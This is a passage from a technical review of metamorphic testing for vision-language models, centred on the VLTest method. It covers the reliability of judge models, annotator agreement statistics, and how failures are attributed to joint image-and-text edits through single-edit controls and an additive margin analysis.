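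Voting works better against preferences that differ from judge to judge. Koyama and colleagues combined several VLMs and reduced the bias towards particular models without losing agreement with people. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. If nine out of ten judges overlook the fifth leg, they will outvote the one that notices it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such mistakes before relying on the judges' agreement.

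### Abstaining, repeating and rewording

A judge that must always give a verdict will sometimes guess. In the last row of the earlier table, judges that had to choose usually preferred the original answer to the altered one, even when people considered the change harmless. VLTest's judge can abstain, and an abstention never confirms a failure. This protects against false failures but can miss real ones when the input is difficult.

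Outputs can also vary without any edit. Duan and colleagues repeated the calls to the commercial models they tested and required the seed and the candidate each to give a consistent result. Between 2.3% and 4.7% of the accepted seeds showed some variation. Suppose a model answers an input wrongly at random one time in five. If one such error makes the input a candidate, the chance that at least three of five new outputs are also wrong is about 6%, so repeating the calls removes most of these cases.

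They don't describe any such repetition for the judge, although judges can be inconsistent too. *BabelJudge* (2026) showed Qwen2.5-7B, a small text model, two answers in both orders. In Swahili, the model preferred the same answer both times in only 48% of cases.

The usual measure of position bias would have missed this problem. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on vision-language judges, describes this measure as the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two orders. The Swahili judge's difference was below 10 points because switches in one direction largely cancelled switches in the other. Testers should therefore also count how many individual verdicts change when the order is swapped. VLTest's judge doesn't choose between two answers, but a tester could still repeat its calls or change the order of the seed and the variant.

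The wording of the instructions also matters. When Khan and colleagues listed the aspects that the judges should score, the share of missed errors in text answers fell from 32–44% to 25–33%. With only a general scoring guide, it was 37–48%, slightly worse than with no guide. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help. Some judges described an error in their explanation but left the score unchanged. Duan and colleagues chose their prompts in the same small pilot as their filter thresholds. Testing a second wording on a sample would show how much their results depend on that choice.

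### Verdicts that contradict each other

A judge model can contradict itself when it decides the expected answer in one call and grades the response in another. For example, it might decide that "brown" is still the expected answer, then mark the tested model's answer of "brown" incorrect.

This can't happen with a candidate failure, because a candidate's output never matches the reference answer. But VLTest also tests each half of a joint edit separately, and the judge checks those inputs too. Of 110,152 joint candidates, 3,101 (2.8%) had at least one such contradiction. In these cases, VLTest uses the second verdict and rejects the joint candidate.

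Human annotators agreed with 85% to 90% of the rejections of this type that they checked. If the output matches the reference but people agree it is wrong, the edit must have changed the answer or spoiled the input, so the first verdict, "preserved", was probably wrong in most of these cases.

This fits the bias towards "preserved" that Duan and colleagues acknowledge, and the errors annotators found included missed changes. *Do Before You Judge* similarly notes that text judges tend to recognise right answers better than wrong ones.

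Such mistakes show up as contradictions only when the model repeats the old answer. If the model gives the correct new answer, the second call compares it with an expected answer that the judge wrongly treats as correct. The judge may then mark the new answer incorrect, and VLTest will confirm a false failure without a contradiction to reveal the mistake.

A tester could measure the bias with variants whose answers are known to have changed, such as drawn scenes from which a program has removed one cube. The share that the judge still labels "preserved" is its rate of missed changes. For photographs, the tester could repeat the first call without the reference answer, have the judge answer the question, and send any disagreement between the two calls to a person.

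### Nine students and two questions

Duan and colleagues recruited nine computer science graduate students, none of them authors of the paper, to check the judge. Two students labelled each input independently, and a third settled disagreements. The students followed the same two steps as the judge, deciding the expected answer before they saw the model's output. They saw neither the judge's verdict nor the name of the method that had generated the input.

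Hiding the verdict matters because people who see a plausible one first may accept it, even if they wouldn't have given it themselves. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a paper about unclear questions to VLMs, reports a correlation of 0.82 as evidence that a judge agrees with people, but its four raters saw the judge's grades for 250 outputs and rated how appropriate those grades were.

Duan and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

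α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the third student settled any disputes, it was 0.82 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the output. The chance correction matters when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of the labels are "preserved", two people labelling at random in that proportion would disagree 18% of the time, so an alpha of 0.82 would mean the first two students disagreed on about 3% of inputs. If the labels were evenly split, the same alpha would mean they disagreed on 9%.

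High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. The students used the same two checks as the judge, and if they also saw the reference answer, they could have had the same bias towards "preserved". A stricter test would have some students answer the edited question without knowing the original answer.

People can also check edits before using them to test a model. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators examine 500 edited chains of mathematical reasoning. Agreement between the annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.82. They judged that adding phrases such as "clearly" preserved the final answer in 99.8% of cases, compared with 94.1% for reordering the steps. But they found that the reasoning still made sense in only 88.7% of the reordered chains. How damaging an edit appears can therefore depend on whether annotators judge the final answer or the reasoning.

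### What 36 out of 40 can show

The judge's precision against the students' labels was 88.8% to 94.6% for VLTest's main configuration, depending on the task and on whether the failure involved a joint edit. The lowest precision for any method was 80.0%, for joint edits to statements about pairs of photographs. Two methods had this score, one that combined variants at random without filters and one that combined variants from two older generators.

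These figures come from small samples. The students labelled at most 40 failures of each type for VLTest and its closest alternatives, and at most 20 for the other methods. For text edits to captions, they agreed with 36 out of 40 (90.0%, 95% confidence interval 76.3% to 97.2%).

The interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method and covers the true rates that could reasonably have produced the sample. If the true rate were 76.3%, a sample of 40 would include 36 or more correct verdicts only 2.5% of the time. If it were 97.2%, the sample would include 36 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Rates outside these limits would make the result even less likely. For the methods with a precision of 80.0% (16 out of 20), the interval runs from 56.3% to 94.3%.

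A tester can estimate the number of labels needed for a smaller margin of error m, where p is the expected precision:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 0.9 and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives about 384 labels. A margin of 5 points needs about 138. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels. A tester who wanted a margin of 3 points for each combination of three tasks and three kinds of edit would need about 3,460 inputs, or 6,900 judgments if two people judged each input.

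Whether this much work is worthwhile depends on how large the difference is. For one model on statements about pairs of photographs, VLTest's text generator found 2.4 times as many confirmed failures as TextFooler. The intervals for precision are 73.2% to 95.8% for VLTest and 62.1% to 96.8% for TextFooler. Even at the low end of its interval and the high end of TextFooler's, VLTest would still have found about 1.8 times as many real failures, whereas a 10% lead would disappear under the same assumptions.

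### Checking the rejected candidates

Precision is measured only on the failures that the judge confirms. When the judge makes the same mistake as the model being tested, it rejects a real failure, so shared mistakes would be hard to find among the confirmed ones. People therefore also have to check some of the rejected candidates.

The students also checked 200 joint candidates that the judge had rejected, 20 for each combination of task and reason. In each group, they agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections. This is fairly good evidence that the judge doesn't mostly repeat the model's mistakes, although agreement on 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 62%.

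The two samples together give a rough estimate of the number of real failures. Out of every 1,000 joint candidates, VLTest accepted 775 and rejected 225. If 92% of the acceptances and 90% of the rejections were right, it accepted 713 real failures and 62 false ones, and rejected about 22 real ones. The number of real failures would then be about 735, so the reported 775 would be about 5% too high. The judge would have kept 97% of the real failures among these candidates.

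This estimate applies only to joint edits in VLTest's main configuration. The students didn't check rejected single edits, and Duan and colleagues note that they don't know how many failures the judge missed for the other methods. If the judge rejected more real failures from one generator than from another, comparing the two would be unfair even if both had the same precision. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, and it makes sense to do the same for each generator.

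### When people disagree about the answer

Two annotators may disagree because one of them was careless or because the input has more than one reasonable answer. In the second case, a third opinion doesn't settle the matter. VLTest takes the majority verdict of three people and rejects the input if all three disagree, so a two-to-one vote counts as much as a unanimous one, even when the question is ambiguous.

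After the shading of the doughnuts changes, two people might call them brown and a third tan. If the model answers "tan", a majority vote would count that as a failure, even though a careful person gave the same answer. One solution is to keep every answer that an annotator seriously considers correct and confirm a failure only when the output is outside that set, so "tan" would pass and "purple" would fail.

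When there are only two labels and people can't agree whether a caption matches an image, both outputs are acceptable, so the input can't reveal a failure. The tester should remove such inputs from the main count and report how many there were. Suppose 1,000 variants produce 80 clear failures and another 30 mismatches on ambiguous inputs. The failure rate is 8% if none of the 30 count and 11% if all of them do. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the ambiguous inputs.

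It also helps to have the annotators answer the question about the seed. If they disagree about the seed too, the question was unclear from the start, and the tester should reword it or drop the seed. If they agree about the seed but not the variant, the edit caused the ambiguity, and the variant can't be used to test whether the model keeps its answer.

Agreement among judges is a poor way to find these cases. The four judges in *What Users Leave Unsaid* had an alpha of 0.867 on outputs for unclear questions, higher than the agreement among VLTest's students on the expected answer. All four were GPT or Gemini models, and models with similar training may interpret a question the same way even when people read it in two ways.

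## How can a failure be traced to two edits together?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, then changes its answer after a tester edits both the image and the wording. Either edit alone may have caused a failure, or the failure may occur only when both edits are present. The new answer may also be right, because the two edits together changed the correct answer, as with the red car and the blue van. The tester sees the same changed output in every case and needs more runs to tell these causes apart.

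Programmers have a similar problem when several changes to a program arrive at once. In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) described a new release of the debugger GDB that differed from the previous one in 178,000 lines and no longer worked with his software. His method, delta debugging, applies half of the changes at a time. If one half makes the program fail, the method searches within that half. If each half works alone but the full set fails, the cause must be a combination of changes from both halves, which Zeller called interference.

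Such combinations are common in ordinary software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, one or two factors trigger most software failures. It gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. A tester who started from normal values and changed only one at a time would never find it.

### Four inputs for each failure

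A joint edit consists of two changes, so four runs cover every combination. Duan and colleagues run the model on the seed, the image edit alone, the text edit alone, and both edits together. In one example, the image shows two women playing tennis, and the caption is "Two women play tennis on a blue court". The image edit changes the shade and texture of the court, and the text edit changes the caption to "Two females are playing tennis on a blue court". The model gave these outputs:

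| | Original caption | Reworded caption |
|---|---|---|
| Seed image | match | match |
| Edited image | match | no match |

They blame the combination only if all of these conditions hold:

- The expected answer is the same for all four inputs.
- The model is right on the seed and on each single edit.
- The model is wrong on the joint edit.

The tennis example meets all three conditions because the caption still describes the image in every case. Duan and colleagues call this an attributed joint failure.

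All four inputs use the VQGAN's rebuilt image, so the blur from rebuilding can't explain a difference between them. But the result applies only to rebuilt images, and the model might handle the same two changes well in a sharp photograph.

### Joint edits without controls

Even a careful comparison is hard to interpret without the single-edit runs. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) searched separately for image edits, text edits and joint edits that made four VLMs draw boxes in the wrong places when asked to locate objects. Joint edits and text edits had statistically similar success rates in nearly every comparison, but the joint edits needed significantly smaller text changes in 12 of 16 combinations of model and scene type.

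The image edits may have helped cause the failures in these cases. But Weissl and colleagues did not test the image and text edits in each pair separately, so some of the smaller text changes may have been enough on their own. Their search also had a fixed limit on the total strength of the edits. A joint search had to divide that total between image and text, so its text changes would tend to be smaller than those of a text-only search even if the image edits had no effect.

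Their joint failures also count as failures only if the edited instructions are still clear. One text edit replaced "elephant" with "ella font". In a study of all three kinds of edit, people found the inputs clear enough to do the task in 60% to 76% of assessments, depending on the model. Some of the remaining inputs may have had no clear expected answer.

### Where the four checks help

VLTest's main configuration produced 110,152 joint candidates. Duan and colleagues checked the joint input first and then the two single edits:

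| Task | Rejected on the joint input | Then rejected on a single edit | Met all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text matching | 17.5% | 2.5% | 80.0% |
| Visual reasoning | 24.1% | 3.7% | 72.2% |
| Visual question answering | 18.8% | 2.6% | 78.6% |
| **All** | **19.7%** | **2.8%** | **77.5%** |

In 8.3% of candidates, only the combination of edits changed the correct answer, which checking each edit separately cannot detect. These cases make up more than two-fifths of the rejections on the joint input. A tester who approved each edit separately and then combined them would have reported about 9,000 false failures. If a tester can run only one check per candidate, it should be on the joint input.

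The 2.8% understates the effect of the single-edit runs. VLTest tests 500 image edits and 500 text edits for each seed before it combines any. It then starts the joint tests with pairs in which neither edit changed the output to something outside the reference answers, and these pairs filled all 1,000 joint tests per seed. The table therefore excludes pairs in which one edit had already visibly broken the model. The 2.8% consists of other problems, such as a single edit that changed the correct answer while the model repeated the old one, or contradictory verdicts from the judge.

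When Duan and colleagues combined the same filtered edits without this ordering, 14.8% of the joint tests used a pair in which at least one edit alone had already produced an output outside the reference answers. With the ordering, about 18% of joint tests produced a candidate. Pairs with an edit that had already failed alone would probably produce candidates more often. If half of them did, they would account for nearly a third of all candidates in the unordered version, and the single-edit runs would be needed to reject them.

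The ordering raised the average yield by 17%, from 121.9 to 142.3 attributed failures per 1,000 joint tests. Duan and colleagues point out that avoiding the 14.8% of tests previously used on pairs that can hardly ever qualify would produce about the same increase, since 1 / 0.852 is about 1.17. The ordering avoids those tests, but it doesn't find pairs that are especially likely to fail.

### How common joint failures are

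The task-specific models had 91 to 197 attributed failures per 1,000 joint tests, and the four general-purpose models had 112 to 250. The larger Qwen3-VL model had 20% to 29% fewer than the smaller one, although each was tested on the seeds it answered correctly.

On visual question answering, VLTest found about 185 attributed failures per 1,000 tests run, about 1.4 times the rate of 128 for an adapted version of MetaRA, the method that mirrored the book cover. The reported ratio of 2.8 overstates VLTest's advantage because it was calculated using the full number of allowed tests, although MetaRA's relations ran out of combinations after about half of them.

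Two of the researchers also sorted a sample of 180 attributed failures by type. In 98, the model had attached a property to the wrong thing or misjudged how things were arranged. Another 34 involved quantifiers, counts or scope, and 26 of these came from visual reasoning, the task in which paraphrases most often changed the correct answer.

### Adding up the two effects

A model can fail only when both edits are applied, even if the edits don't interact. Each may move the model towards a wrong answer, with only the sum of their effects large enough to change the output. When the model's scores are available, Duan and colleagues use them to distinguish this case from an interaction.

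In their doughnut example, the model answers "brown" for the seed and each single edit, but "yellow" for the joint edit. The margin is the log-probability of "brown" minus that of "yellow". It is positive when the model prefers "brown", and a margin of 2.0 means that "brown" is about 7.4 times as probable. If each edit lowers the margin by the same amount whether or not the other is present, the joint margin should be

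predicted margin = image-edit margin + text-edit margin − seed margin.

The following margins are made up:

| | Interaction | Additive failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Image edit only | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Text edit only | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Predicted for both** | **0.1** | **−0.5** |
| Observed for both | −0.5 | −0.4 |

In the left column, the edits separately lower the margin by 0.8 and 1.1. Together they should leave a margin of 0.1, just enough for "brown", but the model answers "yellow", so their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the right column, that sum is already large enough to change the answer to "yellow".

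Duan and colleagues could classify 84,768 of the attributed failures, and 16.5% of these were interactions. The share was highest for visual reasoning, at 21.3% and 22.6% for the two models. The researchers left out 622 PaliGemma failures because the model's scores didn't match the answer it had given.

The other 83.5% are still real failures that single-edit tests would miss. A developer could probably prevent many of them by making the model less sensitive to either edit alone, but that may not work for failures caused by the two edits interacting.

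A failure counts as "additive" here if the sum predicts a failure, even if the predicted margin is not exact. For every pairing of model and task, the observed margin was higher than predicted in at least three-quarters of the failures, as in the right column, so the two edits usually did less damage together than their separate effects would suggest. The classification can also depend on a tiny difference. A predicted margin of 0.05 and an observed margin of −0.05 count as an interaction, while a predicted margin of −0.05 and an observed margin of −1.0 count as an additive failure.

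### Hessel and Lee's additive projection

The same arithmetic can show whether a model combines images and text at all. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, ran a trained model on every text-image pairing in a test set. For each item, they added the average score for its text across all images to the average score for its image across all texts, then subtracted the overall average. The result approximates the model as closely as possible while treating the two inputs separately.

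Suppose there are two photographs, one of a dog and one of a cat, with a caption for each, and the model scores a matching pair 1 and a mismatched pair 0. Each caption and each photograph has an average score of 0.5, so the additive version gives every pair 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, whether or not the caption matches. A model needs interactions to match captions to images, so an interaction in its scores is not a fault in itself. The interactions that VLTest reports are faults because the correct answer stayed the same.

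Hessel and Lee found that replacing LXMERT, a leading model at the time, with its additive version reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, two datasets designed to require both inputs. But on six of seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture, the additive version of the best model did about as well as the original, so a model that can combine the two inputs may gain little from doing so.

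*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also finds large differences between benchmarks. It estimates how much of the information behind a VLM's decisions comes from the text alone and how much comes only from the image and text together. Averaged over 20 models, the text-only share exceeded 60% on three of six benchmarks, including MMMU. On the other three, including POPE, the combined share was larger.

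In VLTest, Duan and colleagues use the additive test to classify each failure from four scores, with one seed as the baseline. Hessel and Lee, by contrast, averaged over a whole dataset and warned that it is difficult to draw conclusions from a model's behaviour on individual cases.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two effects add up also depends on how they are measured. Suppose the margins in a matching task are 4.0 for the seed, 2.0 after the image edit and 1.9 after the text edit. Subtracting both drops from the seed's margin gives a predicted joint margin of −0.1, so a failure would count as additive. The corresponding probabilities of the correct label are 98.2%, 88.1% and 87.0%. Subtracting both drops in probability gives a prediction of 76.9% for the joint edit, so the same failure would count as an interaction.

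This problem is well known in other fields. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on genes and environments, describes an exception. If a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, the reversal remains on any scale that preserves the order of the values.

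The equivalent for a VLM would be an image edit that raises the margin with the original caption but lowers it with the reworded one. Duan and colleagues don't report how many of their interactions are of this kind. The 16.5% share therefore applies to log-probabilities and could differ on another scale.

### Failing inputs and distinct faults

VLTest's results all come from one preprint, and its image edits come from a single image tokenizer, VQGAN, at 256 × 256 pixels. Other generators or higher-resolution images could change both the number of joint failures and the share that are interactions.

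The totals also count failing inputs, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge, and many inputs can expose the same fault. The 85,390 attributed failures came from 600 pairings of a seed and a model, or about 142 each. On average, about 106 image variants and 102 text variants per seed took part in at least one failure, so the failures did not all come from a few unusual variants. But dozens of variants could still expose a single weakness, such as a model confusing brown with yellow whenever the shading shifts and the question is reworded.

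A tester could adapt delta debugging to group such failures. VLTest's image edits replace up to 15 codes at once, and its text edits can change several words. The tester would undo parts of each edit until only the changes needed for the failure remained, then group the failures that needed the same changes. Some partial edits would produce nonsense, such as an ungrammatical question. Zeller allowed for this with a third test result, "unresolved", besides pass and fail. For a VLM, the tester would also have to recheck the expected answer after each step, because undoing part of an edit can change the correct answer.

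If the model's scores are available, *MultiSHAP* (2025) offers another way to narrow down the cause. It calculates the same difference between joint and separate effects for each pair of image patch and word, averaged over different selections of the other patches and words. In the doughnut example, this could show whether the change to "yellow" depends on the word "Which" and the glaze, or on another part of the question and image.
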